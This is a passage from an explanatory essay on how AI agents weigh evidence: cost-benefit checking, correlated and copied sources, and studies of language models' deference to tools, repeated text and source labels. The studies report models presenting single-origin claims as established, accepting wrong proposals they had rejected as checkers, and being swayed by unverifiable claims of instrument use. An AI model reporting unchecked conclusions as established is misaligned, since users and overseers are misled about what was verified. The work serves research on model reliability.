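### Checking instead of weighing

An agent with tools can often get better evidence instead of deciding between the items it already has. A check is worth making when

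c < p × L,

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the action the agent would otherwise take is a mistake, and L is the loss that the check would avoid if so.

Suppose that a lost table would cost the company $50,000 and that running the query costs one cent. If an orchestrator has only the sub-agent's message and is about to answer "yes", it has a 12% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is about $6,000. The query is worth running unless the chance of error is below one in five million. If the orchestrator has already seen eleven names and is about to answer "no", it has an 8% chance of being wrong, and the loss would be a wasted evening, say $500. The expected loss is then $40, which still justifies another query.

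Checking every claim would be wasteful. Suppose an agent is charting support tickets that another model has sorted by topic, and 5% of the labels are wrong. If a wrong label does 20 cents' worth of harm to the chart, the expected loss is one cent per ticket, so it isn't worth spending three cents to reread each one. If the label decides whether a customer gets a $40 refund, the expected loss is $2, and the agent should reread the ticket.

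Most checks miss some errors, so L should include only the losses that the check would prevent. Rerunning the query would catch a timing problem, but rerunning it under the same account would reproduce a permissions problem. The arithmetic example from Kawada and Kellis can be checked with almost no effort, because the answer to 4 × 8 + 5 must end in 7. This check exposes 138 as wrong but not 137. It would catch nine-tenths of a tool's wrong answers if their last digits were random, and none if they were always off by a multiple of ten.

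The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence with no drawbacks never lowers the expected value of a decision, if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. This is because the agent can always look at the evidence and still do what it had planned. Skipping a check therefore makes sense only because of the check's drawbacks, which include time, space in the context window and side effects. Listing the tables is harmless, but running the copying script again might overwrite records.

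When no check is available, the agent has to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Here, losing a table is a hundred times as bad as wasting an evening, so the orchestrator should tell the user to switch off the old database only if the probability of a complete migration is above 0.99. Even the report from the sub-agent that compared row counts doesn't raise the probability that high.

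### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both use them in training. Anthropic published its document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They make an exception where errors would be very harmful, or where somebody could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. By that reasoning, always trusting primary data over reported claims would be a poor general rule, but it might suit an irreversible step such as switching off a database, since nobody could talk the agent out of following it.

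The constitution calls the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to its principals, mainly Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and they consider refusing to deceive oneself part of honesty. They say Anthropic might provide advice on weighting search results of differing reliability in separate guidelines, some of which it may use mainly in training and not publish widely. People outside the company may therefore be unable to see its detailed advice on how far to trust a given kind of page.

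OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new part, "Consider context carefully", on using earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. The model should weigh the usefulness of such material against the risk that it is outdated or misread. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and claim to have saved or deleted something only if it knows that it did. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays invoices asks before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. This follows the checking rule, since asking takes little effort and a payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable.

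OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave tool messages and quoted text no authority to give orders unless a higher-ranking instruction granted it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions has barely changed. An earlier revision, in August, had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

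The October version adds a rule limiting how far a model may act on a claim. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task description or other signs suggest a simulation or a test. A Bayesian agent could reach the same policy by weighing the losses, since mistaking a real system for a test can do lasting damage, while the opposite mistake wastes some effort.

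The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models do not yet fully match it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details seems to have the same problem, since almost any careful clerk would ask about them. An example in which a tool result contradicted a competent colleague's report would better test how a model weighs evidence.

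## When several sources repeat one origin

The sub-agent's message raised the probability of a complete migration from 0.70 to 0.88. If the orchestrator also counted its own note, which only repeats the message, it would reach 0.96 without learning anything new. The orchestrator can easily spot this mistake because it wrote the note itself, but the mistake is much harder to spot when five web pages agree on a date they all took from one forum post.

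### Independence given the truth

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the reports are independent given the truth. Two reports E₁ and E₂ about a claim C meet this condition if

P(E₁ and E₂ | C) = P(E₁ | C) × P(E₂ | C),

and if the same equation holds with not-C in place of C. In other words, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one report is no help in predicting the other. The condition allows sources to agree. Two good thermometers in one room nearly always agree, because both respond to the temperature. They would fail the condition if the same patch of sunlight heated both.

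Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2, and five sources report that it is true. Each source has a reliability of 0.8, so each report multiplies the odds by 4. If the five reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds become 256 to 1 and the probability 0.996. If four of the sources simply copied the first, they would have reported the same thing whether the claim was true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Only the first report changes the odds, which become 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5.

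Many real sources copy some things and check others. Suppose each of the four later sources copies the first with probability c and otherwise makes its own judgement. The likelihood ratio of a later report that agrees is then

[c + (1 − c) × 0.8] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.2].

At c = 0.5 the ratio is 1.5, and the five reports together give a probability of 0.84. At c = 0.9 the ratio falls to 1.07 and the probability to 0.56.

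An agent usually doesn't know whether its sources are independent. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that all five are independent and a 10% chance that they all repeat one report. Five agreeing reports then raise the probability to only 0.82. Five independent sources would all be wrong only about once in 3,000 cases, so if the claim is false, the most likely explanation for their agreement is copying. Ten agreeing reports would raise the probability only to 0.69, because ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree. Even modest doubt about independence therefore limits how much agreement can establish, however many reports there are.

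### Cascades, sensors and databases

Economists have described a version of this problem in which nobody copies carelessly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first signal, sees that it cancels their own, and chooses A because the prior favours it. Since the second person would have chosen A with either signal, their choice gives the third person no new information. The third person is then in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them, and all 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed only their own signal, everyone after them would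 have gone to B.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow their predecessors, whatever their own information suggests. In the paper's simplest model, two identical choices at the start are enough to cause a cascade. If each private signal is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula gives a long queue about a one in four chance of settling on the wrong choice. A majority vote of 100 such signals would almost never be wrong.

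The queue does so badly because people see only their predecessors' choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a queue in which people also see the earlier signals. The signals then accumulate, and a long enough run of contrary ones reverses a bad start. Likewise, a later agent in a chain can correct an early mistake if each agent forwards its evidence, but may have no way to detect the mistake if it receives only conclusions. A small amount of new public evidence can also end a cascade, because the cascade is based on so little information.

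Engineers encounter this problem in sensor networks. Suppose station A estimates a temperature with a standard error of 2 degrees and sends the estimate to station B, which has no thermometer and sends it back. If A averages the two figures as if they were independent measurements, it will calculate a standard error of 1.4 degrees without having measured anything new. Engineers call this double counting, or data incest. One remedy is to record what the stations' estimates have in common and remove it before combining them. When nobody knows what they have in common, a method called covariance intersection combines the estimates so that the calculated error is never too small, whatever the correlation between them. Here it would leave the standard error at 2 degrees. But it would do the same if both stations had their own thermometers, even though the second reading would then be real corroboration.

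Database researchers had to deal with unrecorded copying between sources. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, list false reports that had spread across websites, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, aimed to detect such copying from the data alone. They call two sources dependent if both derive the same part of their data, directly or through other sources, from a common source.

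In the paper's opening example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. The first database is entirely correct. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, which has several errors, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

The method relies on questions usually having one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often share a right answer but will rarely make the same mistake by chance. Let ε be the chance that a source is wrong and n the number of possible wrong values, all equally likely. Two independent sources then both give the true value for an item with probability (1 − ε)², and the same false value with probability ε²/n. If ε = 0.2, n = 100 and copiers copy 80% of their values, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared false value multiplies them by 400. Each disagreement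 divides them by 5.

The method detects copying from shared false values, but it also has to account for copying to work out which values are false, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two steps. In the example, the first round gives a probability of 0.87 that the first two databases are dependent, because they agree on three researchers. Once the answers have improved and settled, the method identifies those three values as true, and the probability falls to 0.18. The three databases with shared errors are still rated very likely to be dependent, and four of the five researchers come out right. The fifth is corrected when the method also estimates how accurate each database is.

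Dong and colleagues then tried the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores, checking 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote was right for 71% of them, and allowing for copying raised this to 83%. Adding estimates of each store's accuracy and of the similarity between lists raised it to 89%. On simulated data in which most sources were copiers, estimating accuracy without allowing for copying gave worse results than a simple vote, because agreement from so many other sources made heavily copied ones seem accurate. An agent that judges a source's reliability by how often other sources agree with it runs the same risk.

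The method also needs sources that overlap on many items. An agent with five pages about one fact can't count shared mistakes, so it has to use whatever evidence of their origins the pages contain, such as citations.

### Whether models notice a shared origin

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested in *LaunderBench* whether language models use such citations. They gave each model five short web pages about an invented subject, with a note of which page cited which, and asked for a fact about the subject and how well established it was. One scenario concerns the melting point of an alloy called Karneth bronze. Four confident reference pages give 924 °C, and all four cite the fifth, a blog by someone who melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the figure a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established and "widely documented across multiple sources".

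The 100 weak-origin scenarios cover 20 subject areas. In some, the pages form a single chain back to the origin. In others, every page cites the origin directly, or two chains that look separate end at the same page. The origins include forum guesses, unsourced wiki edits and satire that later pages repeated as fact. The subjects are fictional so that models can't answer from memory, and the team rejected about 40% of first drafts, for reasons such as a page that revealed the set-up. Of the scenarios, 96 also have a matched control, in which independent primary records support the same claim. In the control for the bronze figure, for example, those records are a laboratory's measurement and an entry in a certified registry.

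The team counted an answer as laundering if it presented a weak-origin claim as established. A model classified the answers, and its classifications matched the majority verdict of five human volunteers on all 72 answers that both examined. Seven of the twelve models tested laundered 29% to 96% of the claims. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) laundered 0% to 5% but accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so general caution doesn't explain their low laundering rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest acceptance rate, partly because it detected that the pages had placeholder web addresses.

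The six models that laundered most cited agreement among several sources as their reason in 79% of their laundered answers. When one page included an editor's note that the figure was unverified and traced to one unsupported source, no model laundered more than 4% of the claims. That result depends somewhat on the instructions, which asked models to be accurate about the strength of the evidence. When asked only to answer the question, GPT-4o-mini ignored the note in 28 of 100 cases.

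Some models may launder claims because they can't tell a first-hand report from a relayed one. Jiao and colleagues tested this ability separately, with stories in which a witness tells someone, who tells someone else, for up to six steps. The model had to say how each person knew the fact. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes. GPT-4o-mini labelled 44 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand, and still mislabelled 41 when given a plain list of who told whom. The same list reduced GPT-4.1's errors from 15 to 1 but increased GPT-4o's from 0 to 29. An inability to follow chains may therefore explain part of GPT-4o-mini's laundering, but not GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o made no errors without the list and still laundered 72% of the weak-origin claims.

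### The origin's wording and the links

The weak-origin scenarios differ from their controls in wording as well as links, because a blogger's hunch reads differently from a laboratory report. A model could do well by noticing the hesitant page without following any links. To separate the effect of wording from that of links, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 more sets of pages, all in the style of neutral registry entries, and made two versions of each. The versions differ only in two citation links, which make the pages depend on either one origin or two independent ones. The last two columns of the table show how often each model called the claim established.

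| Model | Weak-origin claims laundered | Controls accepted | Called established, one origin | Called established, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
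| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

In the main group, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively when nothing but the links changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested outside that group, did so too, calling 18% of the one-origin claims established and 99% of the two-origin ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 laundered almost nothing in the main test, but here they accepted more than half of the one-origin claims.

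When the team rewrote the origin pages to say that the figure was a personal guess, no model described more than 4% of the claims as established in either version. Haiku and Sonnet therefore seem to respond to a weakness stated in the origin. They offer much less protection against a single source that sounds official, as many bad sources do.

### Diagnosing an origin and using the diagnosis

Some models can identify a shared origin when asked but still ignore it when they answer. In the test with neutral pages, GPT-4.1 identified the single origin in 91 of 100 cases, yet called the claim established in 89. When asked to label the pages in the main test, GPT-4o marked 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios as resting on a single unverified source or circular reporting.

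Jiao and colleagues tested when such knowledge starts to affect the answer, using 30 scenarios and giving GPT-4o-mini progressively more help. The model laundered 22 of the 30 claims when it had a full list of which page cited which, and 6 when it also had the list of original pages. It laundered 4 when it first wrote out its own diagnosis and used it in the answer, and none when it was told that everything rested on one unverified origin.

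The team then split the work between two models, as an orchestrator and a sub-agent do. One model read the pages and wrote a briefing, and another answered the question from the briefing alone. When GPT-4o did both jobs and wrote the briefing in ordinary prose, it laundered 76 of the 100 claims. When it also labelled the claim's origin in the briefing, it laundered 3. GPT-4o had judged the origin correctly nearly every time, but its prose briefings left that judgement out.

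Claude Opus 4.8's labels were all correct, and four cheaper OpenAI models given those labels laundered none of 400 weak-origin claims and accepted all 384 controls. GPT-5-mini, which is much cheaper than Opus, also labelled every weak-origin scenario correctly, with the same result. Labels worked equally well as structured fields or fixed English sentences. When Opus was asked to explain the evidence in its own prose, the cheaper models again laundered nothing, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because the prose tended to add caveats.

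These results show that the answering models follow labels, and they follow wrong ones too. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, it marked 41 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios as independently supported. Across the four answering models, 159 of 164 answers with a wrong label called the claim established, compared with none of 236 with a correct one. A system that relies on labels is therefore only as good as the model that assigns them, and testing that model on weak claims alone would be misleading. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labelled all 100 weak-origin scenarios correctly, but only because it called nearly everything weak, including 95 of the 96 controls. (How to build such labels is a matter for a later section.)

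LaunderBench can't show how common laundering is in real use. Its percentages also depend on which model wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models that laundered heavily (four from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash) averaged 67% on the main set, which Claude Opus wrote, but 31% on a smaller set by o3 and 39% on another smaller set by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten commercial models split into the same high and low groups on all three sets.

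The visible links probably helped the models more than any other part of the design. On the real web, a page that copies a figure often doesn't say where it came from, and a search may never find the origin. In a small trial where the models saw only the confident copies, GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 of 30 claims and Haiku laundered 5. Each hand-off in the tests also carried only one claim, whereas a sub-agent's report may contain dozens with different origins.

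A small set of real cases suggests that the pattern isn't limited to invented pages. Jiao and colleagues gathered 20 incidents of circular reporting, such as the spread of "Brazilian aardvark" as a name for the coati. Given only pages that repeated the false claim, GPT-4o-mini labeled it established in 12 cases and Opus in 1. For ten of the incidents, they also added the unsourced Wikipedia revision in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted the claim in 7 of these and counted the revision as another source that agreed. Some of the incidents may have been in the models' training data, so these figures are rougher than those for fictional claims.

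### Paraphrased repetition

Even without links, a reader can notice when several texts make the same argument in different words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models use this similarity. Its dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages that each argue for one side.

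Naphade first recorded a model's answer without any passages, then added up to ten that opposed it. In one condition, the passages came from different documents. In the other, they were paraphrases of a single document. An ideal reasoner would get little from the paraphrases after the first, but all four models changed their answers more often when they received paraphrases:

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
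|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama, different documents worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers.

Repetition may not explain the whole gap. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were passages scraped from the web, most of which the study's graders rated as weak evidence. Smoother prose might persuade a model by itself. The passages also came without dates, authors or web addresses, so the models had less information than a real agent would. But style alone would not easily explain why paraphrases had an advantage only after several had accumulated.

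The effect was weaker when the context already contained one passage for each side. Llama then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain conditions. Naphade suggests that systems should retrieve dissenting passages and remove duplicates. Removing duplicates is harder when the wording varies, and models already discount exact repetition to some extent, as the next section describes. Agents also paraphrase when they summarise each other's work, so one finding can return to an orchestrator in several wordings.

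### Agents that share a model

Sources can be dependent even if they have never communicated. Suppose the user distrusts the sub-agent and starts four more, each in its own context window, to judge from the script's log whether the migration is complete. If all five agents run on the same model, they share its tendencies, which may include taking a clean exit as proof that the script copied everything. If the script exited cleanly without copying everything, all five would probably report success. Their reports are not independent given the truth, because if one agent makes this mistake, the others probably do too.

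Agreement among the five does help rule out errors that vary from run to run, but there may be few such errors. When Jiao and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini three times with some randomness in its choice of words, it laundered an average of 90% of the weak-origin claims, and the rate varied by less than one percentage point between runs. Five copies of the model given the pages about Karneth bronze would probably all describe the melting point as well established.

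Different models make correlated errors, so using several of them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate is higher for models that share a developer or a base architecture, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Adding a second accurate model therefore brings less new information than its accuracy would suggest.

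A benchmark on Colombian law shows that models can be far from independent sources, which limits the value of a majority vote. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair to voting, since nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers.

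For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how many independent sources a group is worth. If n sources are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.3. For human forecasters the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

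The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so errors correlate even among forecasters with no shared flaws. The human figures come from earlier research, and a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions as the models.

Shared habits can also be mistaken for copying. The calculation that made a shared mistake strong evidence of copying assumed that independent sources spread their errors evenly over many wrong values. Two models that are prone to the same wrong answer will look as if one copied the other. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extension that treats a common false value as weaker evidence of copying. An agent weighing the two reports hardly needs to know whether copying or a shared habit explains the match, because the second report adds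 little in either case.

A second agent adds more by gathering new evidence than by giving another opinion. If the user asks it to list the tables in the new database under an administrator's account, it will produce an observation that the first agent never had. The list could still be wrong, but because of something like the timing of the query, not the model's habits. The two agents can run on the same model, as long as the second one looks at something different.

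## How language models weigh claims in practice

How much a message such as "Migration complete" influences a language model depends on tendencies the model acquired in training, not on a calculated likelihood ratio. Researchers have to infer these tendencies from the model's answers. They usually ask it a question, ask again with a conflicting claim in the context, and record whether the answer changes.

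### Early work on conflicts

Early studies mostly tested models with text that contradicted a fact they had memorised. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models readily abandoned a memorised fact after reading one coherent passage that contradicted it, but tended to keep it when the context also contained a passage supporting it. ClashEval, a benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), showed that models replaced correct answers with wrong retrieved ones, though less often when they had been confident in their original answer or the wrong value was implausible. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that a passage's relevance to the question influenced models much more than signs of credibility such as scientific references. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a broken calculator, and the models often copied its errors without noticing.

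Later studies controlled more variables. Some fixed in advance whether the model's memory and the outside claim were each correct, to distinguish sensible from harmful deference. Others changed only the named source of a text. The largest also measured how plausible a model found an answer before anyone proposed it.

### A formula for the change of mind

Kawada and Kellis published that study in September 2026. They ran over ten million trials on twelve open models from four families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and switched off the models' extended reasoning. The problems covered arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics. In separate trials, the model solved each problem alone, judged a proposed answer, and solved the problem after a user or tool had supplied that answer.

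Their results fit this formula, for a report e and any possible answer y:

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y)).

- q(y) is the probability that the model gave to y before the report, and p(y | e) is the probability afterwards.
- The exponent 1 + a is the prior weight, which sets how much of the model's earlier view survives. At 1 all of it survives, and at 0 none does. At 0.5, odds of 100 to 1 shrink to 10 to 1.
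- φ(y) is the tilt, the push from the report. It is zero for every answer except the reported one, whose probability it multiplies by exp(φ).
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

For a Bayesian, a = 0 and exp(φ) is the likelihood ratio of the report. A model can therefore err by discounting its own view, misjudging the report, or both.

In the earlier example, a calculator returns 137 when the answer is 127. If the model's own working favours 127 by 50 to 1 and the report favours 137 by 18 to 1, Bayes' rule favours 127 by 50/18, or 2.8 to 1. A model with a prior weight of 0.4 shrinks its 50 to 1 to 50^0.4, about 4.8 to 1, so the same report leaves it favouring 137 by 3.8 to 1. This model gives the report the correct weight but still gets the wrong answer, as would any model with a prior weight below 0.74.

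Kawada and Kellis showed nine models several wrong values for the same arithmetic problem and compared each model's preference for each value over the truth before and after showing it. In a Bayesian, a value that started out further behind would stay further behind by the same factor, but in the models much of the difference disappeared. The measured prior weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 on arithmetic, and from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 combinations of model and domain outside the core arithmetic tests.

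The shifts toward the reported value were also large. The smallest median shift multiplied that value's probability by about 1,100. By comparison, the calculator in the example justified a factor of 900 when its errors were evenly spread.

The formula is only approximate for the other answers, because part of the push goes to them. The reported value received between 31% and 60% of the total. The formula better predicts whether a model will adopt the reported value, which is what matters for an agent.

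### Users, tools and named sources

In all nine models, the prior weight was lower when the value came as a tool result than when the same value came in a user's sentence. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, kept 0.60 of its earlier view when the value came from a user and none when it came from a tool. The last two columns of the table show how often each model adopted two kinds of wrong value, which the next part explains.

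| Model | Prior weight, user | Prior weight, tool | Adopts other wrong values | Adopts its own usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 47% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 66% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 63% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 56% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 89% | 99% |
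| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 66% | 97% |

Wording alone had a similar effect. A user who wrote "my calculator showed 137" was more persuasive than one who wrote "I believe the answer is 137", by a median of 18 percentage points. Nothing in the context proved that a calculator existed. Anyone who can write into the context can therefore get the extra weight a model gives to instruments by claiming to have used one.

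For arithmetic, it is reasonable to trust a calculator more than a person's guess. But a sub-agent's message also reaches its orchestrator as a tool result. If the same habit applies there, the orchestrator would give "Migration complete" the weight of an instrument reading, even though it is the sub-agent's conclusion. This is an extrapolation, because Kawada and Kellis tested tools that return values, not sub-agents that write reports. The habit also varies by task. For two of the Llama models, the tool's advantage became a disadvantage when the analysis included word problems, linear equations and logical constraints.

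Models also respond to the names of publishers. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models on pairs of news stories, research papers and product offers that had the same content but different source labels. Most of the larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were similar. In a more realistic test, models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked.

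Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. Others are hard to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the organisation's name, but in 53% when shown its X handle. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, though both carry the same information. The models had to choose the better item, so the results are more direct evidence of a preference for certain publishers than of belief in what they report.

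In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favored information from government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Because the facts were fictional and equally plausible, this order reflects the source labels and not the models' memories.

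### Errors the model was already prone to

For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis identified the wrong answer that a model gave most often when it worked alone. They then compared how the model responded to that answer and to other wrong answers of similar size. As the table shows, every model adopted its own usual error more often than the other wrong answers. The difference was greatest for Gemma-4-31B, which resisted the other wrong answers best.

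A Bayesian would also believe a value more often if it already considered that value likely. On most of these problems, the model gave its usual error a higher probability than the truth before it saw any report, so a report of that error confirmed what the model already favored. In most of the models where the effect could be measured, however, the usual error had an additional advantage that its prior probability did not explain.

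Two sources with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. A calculator that fails at random produces many values that a model might flag as implausible, whereas a second copy of the model tends to produce errors that the first copy accepts. Agents that share a model therefore tend to make correlated mistakes and are also unusually likely to accept each other's.

Tests of faulty tools can miss this danger if they replace correct outputs with arbitrary wrong ones. A better test of how an orchestrator handles a bad sub-agent would plant mistakes that the orchestrator's own model makes.

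### Repeated claims

When two different messages arrived one after the other, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, by between 39% and 71% of the first message's effect. This seems to happen because models discount whatever view they already hold, including one that the first message created, though the resulting caution looks useful when sources might have copied from each other. The later message also had more influence, whereas a Bayesian with two independent reports would reach the same conclusion in either order.

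Repeating an identical tool message had little additional effect. Llama-3.1-8B moved about as far after one copy as after eight. The largest increase from one copy to eight was about a quarter, in Gemma-4-E4B.

Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models a government table and a conflicting table from a social media account. All 13 preferred the government table at first, but switched to the other when it was repeated under the same account. The repetition shifted their preferences by 30 percentage points on average. Showing the social media table twice under two different accounts shifted them by 34 points, but showing it once with both accounts named above it shifted them by only 6. The models therefore responded much more to the second copy of the text than to the second source.

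The results may differ because a second copy had less room to matter in the arithmetic trials, where a single tool message had already pushed the model very hard towards its value. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts about which the models had no prior bias, and put a rival table in the same context, so the choice was closer. An agent reading conflicting documents about an unfamiliar system is in a situation more like the second. Naphade's finding that paraphrases of one document change more answers than different documents do also fits the second situation better.

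### Checking and using

Kawada and Kellis's most surprising result concerns formulas made of many clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. Finding values that satisfy every clause is hard, but a model can easily check proposed values by going through the clauses one by one.

Each of twelve models received proposed solutions that broke at least one clause of a formula. When asked to check the proposals, with space to write out their working, eleven models rejected at least 90%, including Qwen3-32B, which rejected all of them, and the other model rejected 73%. When asked to solve the formula with the same proposal in the context, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected as checkers, with Qwen3-32B adopting all of them.

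Checking and solving were separate trials, so a model that adopted a bad proposal had no record of having rejected it. The models could also reason in writing when checking but had to answer at once when solving. When checking was limited to a one-word verdict too, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance once valid proposals were included. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to models not checking the proposals, and less of it to models ignoring verdicts they had reached.

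Giving models room to reason did not by itself stop them from adopting wrong proposals. In physics and biology tasks that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working, ten of the twelve models wrote a median of 33 tokens or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of wrong proposals when it had to answer immediately, 45% in the third of cases where it wrote the least working, and 21% in the third where it wrote the most.

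The gap also varied between domains. In a genetics task that asked for the genes of each member of a family tree, Gemma-4-31B substituted its own solution for 80% of the proposals it had rejected as a checker, and Llama-3.3-70B did so for 62%. Current models normally reason before answering, so the figures from the logic task may overstate the problem for them.

The result is a reason not to assume that an agent has checked a claim just because it can. An orchestrator may be able to notice that eleven names are fewer than twelve and still pass on "Migration complete" if its task is to answer the user. Its developers could make the comparison a separate step and put the result into the context before the orchestrator answers. Jiao and colleagues' experiment on shared origins offers some support for this approach, since GPT-4o-mini repeated far fewer weak claims as established after writing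 out its own diagnosis of the evidence.

### Inside the network

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Researchers can copy these numbers from one run to another, or block the connections between tokens, and see how the answer changes. Kawada and Kellis used these interventions to trace how a reported value determines the answer.

Showing Llama-3.1-8B a reported value raised that value's rank among possible outputs roughly a thousandfold but hardly changed the correct answer's rank, so the report worked mainly by promoting its own value. The effect also depended on the model taking the number as an answer to the current problem. Acceptance fell from 86% to 33% when the same number appeared in the same position but belonged to an unrelated problem.

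The team then copied internal states from runs with a different reported value. In early layers, the state at the reported number's position affected the answer more than the state at the position where the model writes its answer. This reversed 79% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Qwen3-8B. Blocking the model's attention to the reported number at the right layers removed much of the report's influence and restored the model's earlier preference.

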